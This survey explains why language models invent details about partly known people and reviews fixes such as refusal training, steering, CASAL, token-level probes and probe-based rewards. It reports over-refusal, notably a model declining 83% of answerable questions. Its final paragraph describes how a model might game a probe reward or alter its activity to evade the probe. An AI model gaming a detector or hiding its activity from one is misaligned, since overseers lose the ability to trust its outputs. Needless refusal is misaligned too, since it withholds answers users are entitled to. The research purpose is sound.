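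Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue usually notices that recall has failed and holds back. But the models in Calderon and colleagues' tests rarely gave partial answers or declined to answer, so when they failed to recall a stored fact, they nearly always gave a definite wrong answer. The prompts probably encouraged this by asking for only a short answer.

### When to refuse and when to try again

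If a model never learned the reserve player's school, it should decline to answer, because more reasoning gives it more chances to invent one. If the school is stored, more computation or a better question is a better response than declining, because the model might be able to retrieve it.

Whether reasoning or refusal is the more important remedy depends on the model. For every 1,000 facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 failed to recall 385 without thinking. With thinking, it recalled 223 of these, and 122 of the remaining 162 were stored. Gemma 3 4B failed to recall 896, and step-by-step reasoning recovered only 40. Refusal is therefore the main remedy for a small model, while a system built on GPT-5 would lose many good answers if it refused at the first failure. Even GPT-5 should decline when reasoning doesn't help, because the user would get a wrong answer whether or not the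 fact is stored.

Rewording a question does not seem to be enough to improve recall. Calderon and colleagues compared Wikipedia-like and conversational versions of their questions in 104 tests and found no significant difference, although recall of an individual fact could still depend on the phrasing. Models did better when given the surrounding passage, a question in the same direction as the source text, or a list of possible answers. The related words in Fu and colleagues' experiment also raised accuracy by seven points. A user who mentions the player's team and home town may therefore get a better answer than one who gives only his name. If those details are wrong, though, the model may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

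Users can't tell which remedy a question needs, even from the model's own yes-or-no judgement. Fu and colleagues scored these judgements by whether the answer was right, so a "no" can mean that the model lacks the fact or that it can't recall it. Asking for the judgement after some reasoning may help. On 440 mathematics problems, the judgement's AUROC rose from 0.60 when the model had only the question to 0.91 when it had its full solution. The researchers didn't report the same test for facts about people, where there is no calculation to check.

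Reasoning can also lead to fabrication. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) confirmed that reasoning helps models give answers to simple factual questions that they would otherwise almost never produce, but also found that a false fact in the reasoning makes a false final answer more likely. If a model invents a home town for the player while trying to remember his school, it may then name a school in that town. Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by favouring reasoning without false factual statements, which requires a way to check the statements first.

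## How training separates recognising a name from knowing the facts

A person's name appears in nearly every document about them, but a particular fact may appear in only one. A model could therefore get many chances to learn the name and very few to learn the fact. If the reserve basketball player appears in 300 training documents, for example, nearly all of them would include the player's name, but only one might include a particular fact about the player.

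| What the text mentions | Documents (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| His name | 300 |
| His team | 280 |
| His birthplace | 6 |
| His school | 1 |

Training adjusts the model's weights slightly with each document. If 300 documents name a player, and many mention the player's team but only one mentions their school, the model may end up recognising the name and linking it firmly to the team, while the one mention of the school has barely affected the weights.

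This is a hypothesis, but research on how models learn facts gives it some support. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, which found that a fact becomes slightly more probable to the model each time it appears in training, and that this gain fades if the fact doesn't appear again. If names work the same way, training would renew the gain 300 times for the player's name but never for his school.

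### Invented biographies

Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on invented people, which let them control what the models could learn. The standard setup had 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The researchers drew these attributes independently, so a model couldn't work out one from another. Each biography had six sentences in random order, one per attribute, and every sentence repeated the full name. For each person, the researchers held back some sentence patterns and used them to test whether the model had learned the facts or only the wording.

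The standard model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters. It trained for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies in each step, so it saw about 32 biographies of each person.

The researchers mainly measured loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gives the true attribute a probability of $p$. There were 200 universities, so a model that had learned nothing about individuals could at best give each one a probability of 1/200, for a loss of about 5.3. A lower loss means the model has learned something about particular people.

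At first, the model quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed at the level of a model with no information about individuals, and this plateau lasted longer the more people the training data included. Finally, the model began to link names to attributes.

The plateau seems to be the time the model takes to build the attention circuits that carry information from a name to the answer. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new model skipped it. The attention that joins the parts of a name developed much earlier, within a few hundred steps. So the model was combining the parts of names before it had learned facts about anyone, although that doesn't mean it already recognised particular people. The researchers caution that this early start may be specific to their data, where the name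 helps to predict which sentence comes next.

### Confident errors about unseen people

The researchers also tested the models on 16,000 people who weren't in the training data. Shortly after the plateau, as the models began to learn about the people they had seen, they began to give confident false answers about the people they hadn't.

This overconfidence raises the loss. Suppose the model gives one wrong university 60% probability and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining 199. The true university gets about 0.2%, and the loss is 6.2, which is worse than the 5.3 from giving all 200 equal probability. During the plateau, the model had in effect spread its guesses over all the universities. Once it could recall facts, it treated new names somewhat like names it had learned.

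The model made these errors about unfamiliar names, and it had no tendency to refuse that familiarity could have suppressed, so confident fabrication can be a side effect of learning to recall facts. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data, so it retained some signal that they were unfamiliar. A chat model could later learn to use that signal to decide when to refuse.

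The experiment doesn't test the hypothesis about names and facts, because every biography included all six attributes. The closest case is a version with 128,000 people, 8,000 of them "celebrities". The model saw about 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each other person. It learned the celebrities' attributes but got only about half of the other people's right. It may have known half the facts about each of these people or all the facts about half of them, and only in the first case would they be partly known.

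Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by leaving a person's university out of all but one biography and training a probe for name familiarity at regular intervals as the model trains. If the hypothesis is right, the probe should detect that the name is familiar long before the model can give the university, and in some cases the model should never learn it.

### What new people do to old facts

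A model could also end up only partly knowing a person because it learns facts about them and later loses them. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on new people only, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The loss was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model to recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Further training on people the model had already seen caused no such collapse.

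The attention patterns hardly changed during this training, so the model could probably still carry information from a name to the answer. The researchers reproduced the main results in a tiny network with no attention, and concluded that the damage is mostly in the MLPs, where new associations overwrite old ones. They didn't test whether the original names stayed familiar. If the names did, later training would turn well-known people into partly known ones.

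*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported similar damage in a much larger model. The researchers were testing a common suspicion that fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks teaches it to make things up. They asked PaLM 2-S, then a Google base model, each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. Each time, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used these answers to sort the facts into four grades.

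| Grade | Top answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, the model's top answers for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director and actor, but its sampled answers included the correct one, journalist. Each fact is graded separately, so someone's occupation can be highly known while their birthplace is unknown. This describes partly known people better than a single grade per person would.

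Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If they stopped training when accuracy peaked, the unknown facts did little harm, but with longer training accuracy fell as the model learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

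$K$ is the share of all fine-tuning examples that are known and that the model now answers correctly, and $U$ is the share that are unknown and that it now answers correctly. If half the examples are known and the model has learned only those, its predicted accuracy is 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, its predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%.

Training only on unknown facts had a larger effect. After 50 passes through the data, the model answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. The researchers measured accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, so the drop is better evidence that the model lost access to old facts than that it learned to invent details.

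The damage came almost at once in the small models trained on invented biographies, but late in PaLM 2-S's training. The small models had learned only biographies, so new ones may have disrupted their knowledge more easily, but neither study tests this.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two related findings. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which suggests that the model applies them too widely. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, its response imitates the responses to unknown examples in its fine-tuning data. If those responses give specific answers, the model learns to do the same, so developers can try replacing them with refusals.

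### Questions that teach a model to refuse

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse some questions it couldn't answer correctly. Meta's developers had the model answer questions about passages from its pre-training data, several times each, and looked for questions where its answers were consistently informative but wrong. They then had Llama 3 write refusals for those questions and trained it on those refusals. They wanted the model to "know what it knows", without adding new facts. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google also trained Gemma 2 on examples that encourage refusals.

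Such data could easily teach a model to rely on how familiar a name is, because models make most of their errors about people who rarely appear in their training data.

| Invented group | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar names | 400 | 380 |
| Partly known people | 200 | 120 |
| Well-known people | 400 | 40 |

The developer trains the model to refuse the 540 questions it got wrong and to answer the other 460. A model that refuses whenever the name is unfamiliar will respond as intended to 820 of the 1,000 questions without checking whether it has the requested fact. But it will give 160 false answers, 120 of them about partly known people.

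Training would still reward a model for doing better than this rule, but the rule is easy to learn. The model detects familiarity early, and Ferrando and colleagues found that features from the base model already affect refusal in the chat model. The refusals that Cheang and colleagues trained into Llama 3 8B also fit this rule, although the model may have used some other sign that recall had failed.

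Meta's procedure should encourage this shortcut less than a list of made-up names would, because its questions come from passages in the training data. Every name has therefore appeared there at least once, and the model may have learned a lot about some of the people. But for the same reason, some of the refusals probably concern facts that the model has stored and could recall with more reasoning.

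Developers could remove the shortcut by training the model on two questions about each person, one that it answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. Recognising the name would then not help the model decide when to refuse, so it would have to use some signal about the requested fact. Fu and colleagues successfully trained models to judge which questions they can answer, which suggests that this could work, at least partly. If a model trained on such pairs invented fewer details about partly known people than one trained on the usual data, the usual choice of refusal examples would be part of the reason models invent them.

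### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain false answers without appealing to familiarity. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that pre-training makes some false answers unavoidable in a base model, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three chatbots also gave false titles for his doctoral thesis, all about algorithms or machine learning, so they seem to have associated him with roughly the right field.

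For pre-training, Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate on such facts satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the share of them that give a fact found nowhere else in the data. $w$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from how often it is right, and is usually small after pre-training.

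The proof builds on a statistical idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern birthdays that appear only once, then roughly 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern birthdays that never appeared. The model can only guess at these. With 100 million examples and a $\delta$ of zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the correction terms are larger than $s$, so the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

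The proof depends on how often the training text gives the answer to a particular question, so the player's school counts as a fact that appears once, even though his name appears in 300 documents. The result fits the hypothesis about names and facts, but it would hold whether or not the model recognised his name. The proof also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, whereas a real player's school is often near his home town.

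*Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of the earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which this proof extends. That theory defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid answers from errors and adds prompts and "I don't know" responses.

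A model that always says "I don't know" makes no such errors, so Kalai and colleagues need a different argument for chat models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. If the model has a 20% chance of naming the right school, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and a refusal earns none. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for errors. At a threshold of 50%, the deduction is one point, and the guess is no longer worthwhile:

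$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.6$$

The evidence for this part is a survey of ten widely used tests. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score an admission of ignorance below a decent answer that contains a fabrication. The survey shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much this changes models. Developers don't usually train directly on these tests, and some train on refusals that the tests would penalise. Training the same model with and without credit for "I don't know" would measure the effect.

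Scoring rules could explain why models such as Bielik, which recognise names but hardly ever refuse, guess so freely. They don't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to name a paper by Josh Batson but names one for Andrej Karpathy, since wrong guesses go unpenalised in both cases. To treat the two differently, Haiku needs some internal sign of whether it is likely to be right, and the familiarity of the name may be that sign. So the two accounts are mostly compatible, because incentives affect how willing a model is to guess and familiarity affects when it does.

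This also means better scoring might not be enough. If a familiar name makes the model act as if it had an 80% chance of being right when the real chance is 20%, it will answer even when a wrong answer loses a point. Training with that deduction could correct the overconfidence, but only if the model has a more accurate signal to use than the name's familiarity.

### Neurons linked to compliance

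In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace fabrication to over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the answer is false or unsafe. They looked for individual MLP neurons that are more active when a model gives a false answer.

Researchers asked six chat models general-knowledge questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without refusing. They measured each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's total output, averaged over the words that contained the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from as few neurons as possible. They used the name "H-Neurons" for the neurons whose larger contributions predicted a false answer, usually fewer than one in 1,000.

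The table compares this classifier with one that uses the same number of random neurons. The figures are the percentage of responses that each classified correctly.

| Model | General knowledge, H-Neurons | General knowledge, random | Invented things, H-Neurons | Invented things, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
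| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

H-Neurons did better than random neurons on general knowledge in all six models, and on questions about things that don't exist in five. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where they did worse than random neurons, so the signal doesn't always carry over to pure invention.

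Gao and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect compliance by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and give harmful instructions. The increases weren't always steady, and the smallest model became less likely to give in to objections at high factors.

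The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, and chat training had changed the H-Neurons less than most others. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons arise in pre-training. That seems right, but it makes "over-compliance" a less natural description, because a base model hasn't been trained to please users. The neurons may just support giving some answer, which chat training then turns into compliance.

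Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection worked again on general knowledge in Gemma (AUROC 0.81) and on biomedical questions (0.97), but less well on a set of questions from web searches (0.63). The particular neurons seem less important. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons that the method selected across three datasets were strongly correlated with neurons it hadn't selected, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave noticeably different sets.

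Switching the selected neurons off also had little effect. In Gemma, it lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If these neurons mainly caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. But the grader counted refusals as wrong, so a model that refused more often would also have scored lower.

Over-compliance and familiarity could explain different steps. The familiarity signal appears when the model reads the name, before it answers, whereas Gao and colleagues identified their neurons from activity during the answer. They also left refusals out of their classifier's training data, so it separates false answers from true ones, not answers from refusals. A familiar name might stop the model from refusing, and these neurons might then help it produce an answer.

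The accounts differ on which people a model should invent details about most often. A general tendency to comply should lead it to invent details about strangers as readily as about partly known people, whereas familiarity should lead it to invent more about the partly known people. Researchers could test this by scaling the H-Neurons while asking about both groups and counting the refusals. If turning the neurons down restored refusals equally in both groups, that would favour over-compliance. If the model still answered more often about partly known people, familiarity would have an effect that compliance doesn't explain.

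## Using these signals to reduce fabrication

A model's internal activity contains information about whether a name is familiar and, to a lesser extent, whether an answer is right. Researchers have tried to reduce fabrication by changing the relevant features, by training models to respond to them, and by using probes to check each detail as a model writes it. Most of these methods reduce false answers, but making the model refuse every question would also do that.

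### What a fair test must measure

A fair test should count both wrong answers and correct answers that a method turns into refusals. It should report these counts separately for partly known people, because an overall average can hide poor results for that group. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers, 80 about people it has never encountered and 20 about people it partly knows. A filter that blocks only the names the model has never encountered would remove 80% of the errors, but none of the errors about partly known people.

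*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 chat models on short questions generated from Wikipedia pages and, separately, on invented names. The table shows five of the models, with their Wikipedia results converted into shares of all questions asked. The last column shows how often each model treated an invented name as real.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Treated an invented name as real |
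|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 8.2% | 83.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8% | 40.1% | 20.0% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.3% | 74.9% | 7.8% | 86.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second-best of the 13 models when judged only on invented names. But it refuses 83% of the questions that Wikipedia answers, which means much of its caution is unrelated to whether a name exists. GPT-4o gives six times as many correct answers as Llama and about five times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

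Bang and colleagues count every refusal of a Wikipedia question as a mistake because they assume the models have learned those pages. That is too harsh on small models. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B had stored fewer than half of the Wikipedia facts they tested, and a model that lacks a fact should decline to answer.

The invented names in HalluLens don't test how a model answers questions about partly known people. The researchers made some by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and had language models suggest others for businesses, events and products. None are names of people. A model can do well by refusing to answer whenever a name looks unfamiliar, but that rule fails for partly known people, whose names look familiar. A model could reject every invented name in the benchmark and still credit Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't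 write.

The Wikipedia questions probably include some people that models only partly know. But the results are grouped by how well connected each page is to the rest of Wikipedia, and that doesn't show whether a particular model recognises the name.

One part of the benchmark comes closer, because it places invented businesses and events in real cities and countries that books mention rarely, moderately or often. The paper contradicts itself about the result, reporting that models accepted the fewest inventions in places mentioned moderately often, but then explaining why they would refuse less and invent more there.

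Testing a method on partly known people would require names that the model demonstrably recognises, with at least one question about each person that it answers correctly and one that it answers incorrectly. A method that only detects familiarity would give the same result for both questions.

### Changing the features directly

If certain features mark a name as known or unknown, adjusting them might make a model refuse at the right times. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tried this on Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained to reason before answering and much larger than the versions of Gemma 2 that Ferrando and colleagues studied.

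The best latent found in the search, in layer 31, separated known from unknown entities of different types with an AUROC of 0.814. As in Gemma 2, the signal was strongest in the middle layers. But two simpler methods scored at least as well. A linear probe on the next layer reached 0.887, and a direction calculated by subtracting one group's average activity from the other's reached 0.859. The 95% confidence intervals for the latent (0.731 to 0.898) and the probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap a lot, and Vicentino treats the methods as statistically indistinguishable. The latent may be easier to interpret, but there is no sign that it is a better detector.

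Steering with that one latent did not improve the model's refusals. Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the autoencoder's dictionary. This had a much larger effect than removing 200 random features, four to eight standard deviations away from the random results. By that measure alone, the intervention seems successful.

An audit of the answers showed otherwise. Vicentino had a Claude model grade the responses about known entities.

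| Responses about known entities | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Neither (calculated from the other two) | 30% | 23% |

If the responses in the last row were mostly refusals, the intervention made the model answer more questions about known entities. But the extra answers were wrong, and the model no longer gave the few correct answers it had given before. A researcher who counted only refusals might mistake this for better judgement, since a model should answer questions about things it knows.

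The random control shows that removing these particular features affects the model's behaviour, beyond the general disruption that removing any 200 features might cause. Someone still has to grade the answers to find out whether the effect is good or bad, because a harmful intervention can differ from a random one just as much as a helpful one can.

The starting figures are also odd, because the model answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly. The questions may have been very hard, or "known" may mean little more than that the model recognises the name. If the label means only that, many of these entities would be partly known, and the experiment would be more relevant to partly known entities than it first appears.

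Removing the features increased the number of wrong answers, so they may normally help the model recall facts or avoid giving false ones. Turning the features up would test this. Vicentino describes the result as a circuit for inducing hallucination, but the opposite intervention wouldn't necessarily reduce hallucination.

Other experiments have had more success at changing behaviour. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report that steering along directions associated with confabulation changes how a model responds to unknown entities, with little disruption. Brzezinka's steering also moved Gemma-4-12B between refusing and answering. Neither result contradicts the audit of Qwen, because making a model more cautious about people it doesn't know is a different task from making it answer correctly about people it recognises.

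### Training the difference into the model

Steering requires a program that alters the model's activity every time someone uses the model. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained one layer of a model to make a similar change without that program.

They sorted questions by asking each one ten times. A question counted as known if the model answered correctly at least seven times and as unknown if it answered wrongly at least seven times. The researchers recorded the activity at the end of each question and averaged it for the two groups. For an unknown question $x$, they set a target

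$$t(x) = a(x) + \alpha\,(\bar a_{\text{unknown}} - \bar a_{\text{known}})$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's original activity, the barred terms are the two averages and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. For a known question, they added the difference in the opposite direction. They then trained the layer to produce activity as close as possible to these targets. The training never used the text of a refusal. It only moved the two groups further apart, so that the later layers, which already produced some refusals, would produce them more reliably.

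The table gives results on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and on questions about things of widely varying popularity (PopQA). In each case, the test questions came from a different part of the dataset than the training questions.

| Measure | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to unknown questions | 50.7% | 32.4% | 74.4% | 23.4% |
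| Refusals of known questions | 7.9% | 11.7% | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| Accuracy on known questions | 95.8% | 90.1% | 91.1% | 84.3% |

The accuracy and refusal rates for known questions add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions the model answered. If so, correct answers fell from about 75% of known PopQA questions to 68%, and wrong answers rose from about 7% to 13%. For every 100 unknown and 100 known questions, the model would give about 45 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer correct ones. That is a good trade for most purposes, although it makes the model less reliable on questions it used to answer well.

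Ordinary fine-tuning methods reduced false answers on PopQA by about as much as CASAL did. CASAL's main advantage is efficiency. Yang and colleagues report that it matched the other methods with 640 training examples instead of 12,800, and that its training needed about a thirtieth of the computation per token.

They also trained the model on TriviaQA and tested it on the questions about players, films, cities and songs from the Gemma 2 study. False answers to unknown questions fell from a reported 50.7% to 11.7%. But the paper gives the same starting figures, 50.7% false answers and 95.8% accuracy, for the TriviaQA web questions. Elsewhere, it gives the starting accuracy for the players, films, cities and songs as 88.6%. One set of figures may be a copying error, so the size of this improvement is uncertain.

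CASAL labels questions rather than names, which should help with partly known people. The same person can appear in both the known and unknown groups, and the activity at the end of a question can reflect which fact the user wants. But if most unknown questions concern unfamiliar people, the difference between the groups' average activity will still mostly measure familiarity. The researchers don't separate unknown questions about familiar names from the rest. They also discard any question that the model answered correctly four to six times out of ten, which removes many facts that it has stored but recalls unreliably.

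Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked much better on unassociated errors than on associated ones. Breaking down CASAL's results the same way would show whether moving the average activity works better than training on written refusals.

### Checking details as the model writes

A familiarity check produces one result for a whole biography, but most biographies of partly known people mix true and false details. If a model correctly gives the reserve basketball player's team and then invents his school, a useful detector should flag only the school. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this as the model writes.

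The researchers started with more than 20,000 prompts asking for long, specific answers about academic topics, famous people, citations and court cases. They collected answers from five chat models and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark the names, dates, places, citations and similar details in them, then search the web for evidence on each one. They treated a detail as false if Claude labelled it "not supported" or found too little information to decide.

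To check these labels, they asked a person to verify 50 details independently, and the person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. They also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A detector trained and scored on such labels will inherit some of these mistakes.

The probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1:

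$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's activity at token $i$ in a layer near the end of the model, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The score for a detail is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may appear only at the final digits, so averaging over the whole phrase would lower the score.

The researchers also trained a stronger version that adds small adjustable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the model's earlier layers. This table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The "caught" columns show the share of false details each method detected at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of true ones.

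| Method | AUROC, long answers | Caught, long answers | AUROC, short answers | Caught, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 | 50% |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in an answer were under the model's predictions, and token entropy measures how widely those predictions were spread. Both probes outperformed these measures and semantic entropy, and the gap was larger for long answers. The probes also worked on medical questions and mathematics, although the researchers hadn't trained them on either.

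The table also shows that even the best probe makes mistakes. In a biography with 50 details, 10 of them false, it would flag about 7 of the false details and 4 of the true ones at this threshold. A reader could check those 11 details, but a program that deleted them would remove some correct information and leave 3 fabrications.

The probe has an advantage over a familiarity check partly because it runs after the model has written an answer. Once the model has written "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace, for example, the probe can use the activity produced by the name, the relation and the proposed answer together, which may reveal a mismatch that the name alone can't. Luo and colleagues had also found that written answers carried evidence of their truth that didn't depend on the question.

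Evidence of fabrication can also come from a model that didn't write the answer. Obeso and colleagues ran one model's probe on text that another model had written, and the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. Because the reading model didn't generate this text, its probe must rely on how the model processes it. Probes on larger models generally did better, which suggests that the probes make some use of the reading model's own knowledge.

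The probes may also gain some of their accuracy from a simpler clue, the kind of detail, because models probably invent exact dates, case numbers and citations more often than they invent well-known cities. Comparing true and false details of the same kind, such as birthplaces, would control for this. The probes' good results in mathematics suggest that they don't depend only on the kind of detail.

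For partly known people, the biggest limitation is that some false details name real things and are wrong only in connecting them to the person. Chicago and the ImageNet paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed to Karpathy both exist. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets fabricated details and can miss wrong relationships between real things, although Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase as false in such cases. Associated errors, which Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect before the model answered, often involve these wrong relationships.

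The labels could also be wrong for obscure people. If the only record of the player's school is an old newspaper that the web search doesn't find, the true answer counts as a fabrication. A detector could then learn to flag details because they are poorly documented. The prompts included biographies of famous people, and each model must have known some of them only partly, but there are no separate results for those cases.

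### Stopping when the risk is high

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt Llama 3.3 70B as it answered SimpleQA's short factual questions. If any token's score passed a threshold, their program replaced the answer with a refusal. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. As the threshold was lowered, the model answered fewer questions but got a larger share of them right.

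The researchers estimate that meaningfully reducing false answers required giving up about half of the correct ones. If the model originally answered 230 out of 1,000 questions correctly, it would lose about 115 of those answers. Refusing half of all answers at random would also halve the number of wrong ones, so the probe helps only if it removes more than half of the wrong answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet reliable enough for production use.

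Refusal may be the wrong response to a warning. In a long biography, a program could instead ask the model to reconsider one detail and keep the rest. If the model has stored the fact, as it often had in Calderon and colleagues' tests, extra reasoning might recover it.

### Rewarding corrections

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 to reconsider flagged details in this way. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

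In their system, one probe finds the details in the model's text that could be true or false, and another estimates how likely each one is to be fabricated. When that likelihood is high, the system separately prompts the model to keep, withdraw or correct the detail. Further probes then score the model's response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The researchers trained separate scoring probes for withdrawals and corrections, because a good withdrawal identifies the doubtful detail and admits uncertainty, while a good correction also has to supply the right fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, provided the probes' training labels. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by scores for readability and staying on topic. The researchers also pushed the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 withdrawals, since it could otherwise have learned to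 withdraw everything.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false details than the original model. That reduction has three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model invents less, even without the probes | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make the model invent less afterwards | 35 |
| The corrections and withdrawals resolve false details | 13 |

Only 10 of the 58 points come from what the trained model does on its own. The rest require the probes to run while it writes, and reaching the full 58 also requires generating 32 responses to each flagged detail and choosing the best. The original model, before this training, achieved a reduction of about 31% when the researchers added the probes and placed its corrections in the text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from interrupting the model at the right moments.

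Somewhat surprisingly, the largest part of the effect comes from details the system never had to correct. Once the text contains an admission of error, the model seems to continue more cautiously. It also makes fewer claims, about 59 per answer, down from 64. This removed some false details, but the 7% drop is too small to explain the whole effect. The trained model on its own made as many claims as before, so a drop in claims can't explain its 10-point improvement.

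The probes still missed about 44 of every 100 false details that the trained model produced. Of the 56 or so they caught, the model corrected 12, properly withdrew 20 and mishandled the other 24.

About 15% of the details that the system flagged were true, according to Gemini. The model can keep a true detail, but the reward for withdrawals and corrections gives it a reason to change what it wrote. The 58% figure covers only false details, so it doesn't show how many true ones the system withdrew. That number is especially important for partly known people, because a detail that the model learned from one or two documents may look uncertain even when it is right.

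Scores on most general benchmarks barely changed after training. The largest drop was two percentage points, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, which is close to an even split.

### The cost of the reward and the risk of gaming it

The probes made the training rewards much cheaper to compute. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. They still needed Gemini's labels to train the probes.

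The researchers also generated 256 responses to each false detail and chose one using either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings. The success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the probes. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model's activity can contain information about errors that is missing from its stated judgement.

Using a probe as a reward is risky, however, because a model could raise its score without becoming more accurate, by finding false responses that the probe wrongly classifies as accurate. It could even change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects false details.

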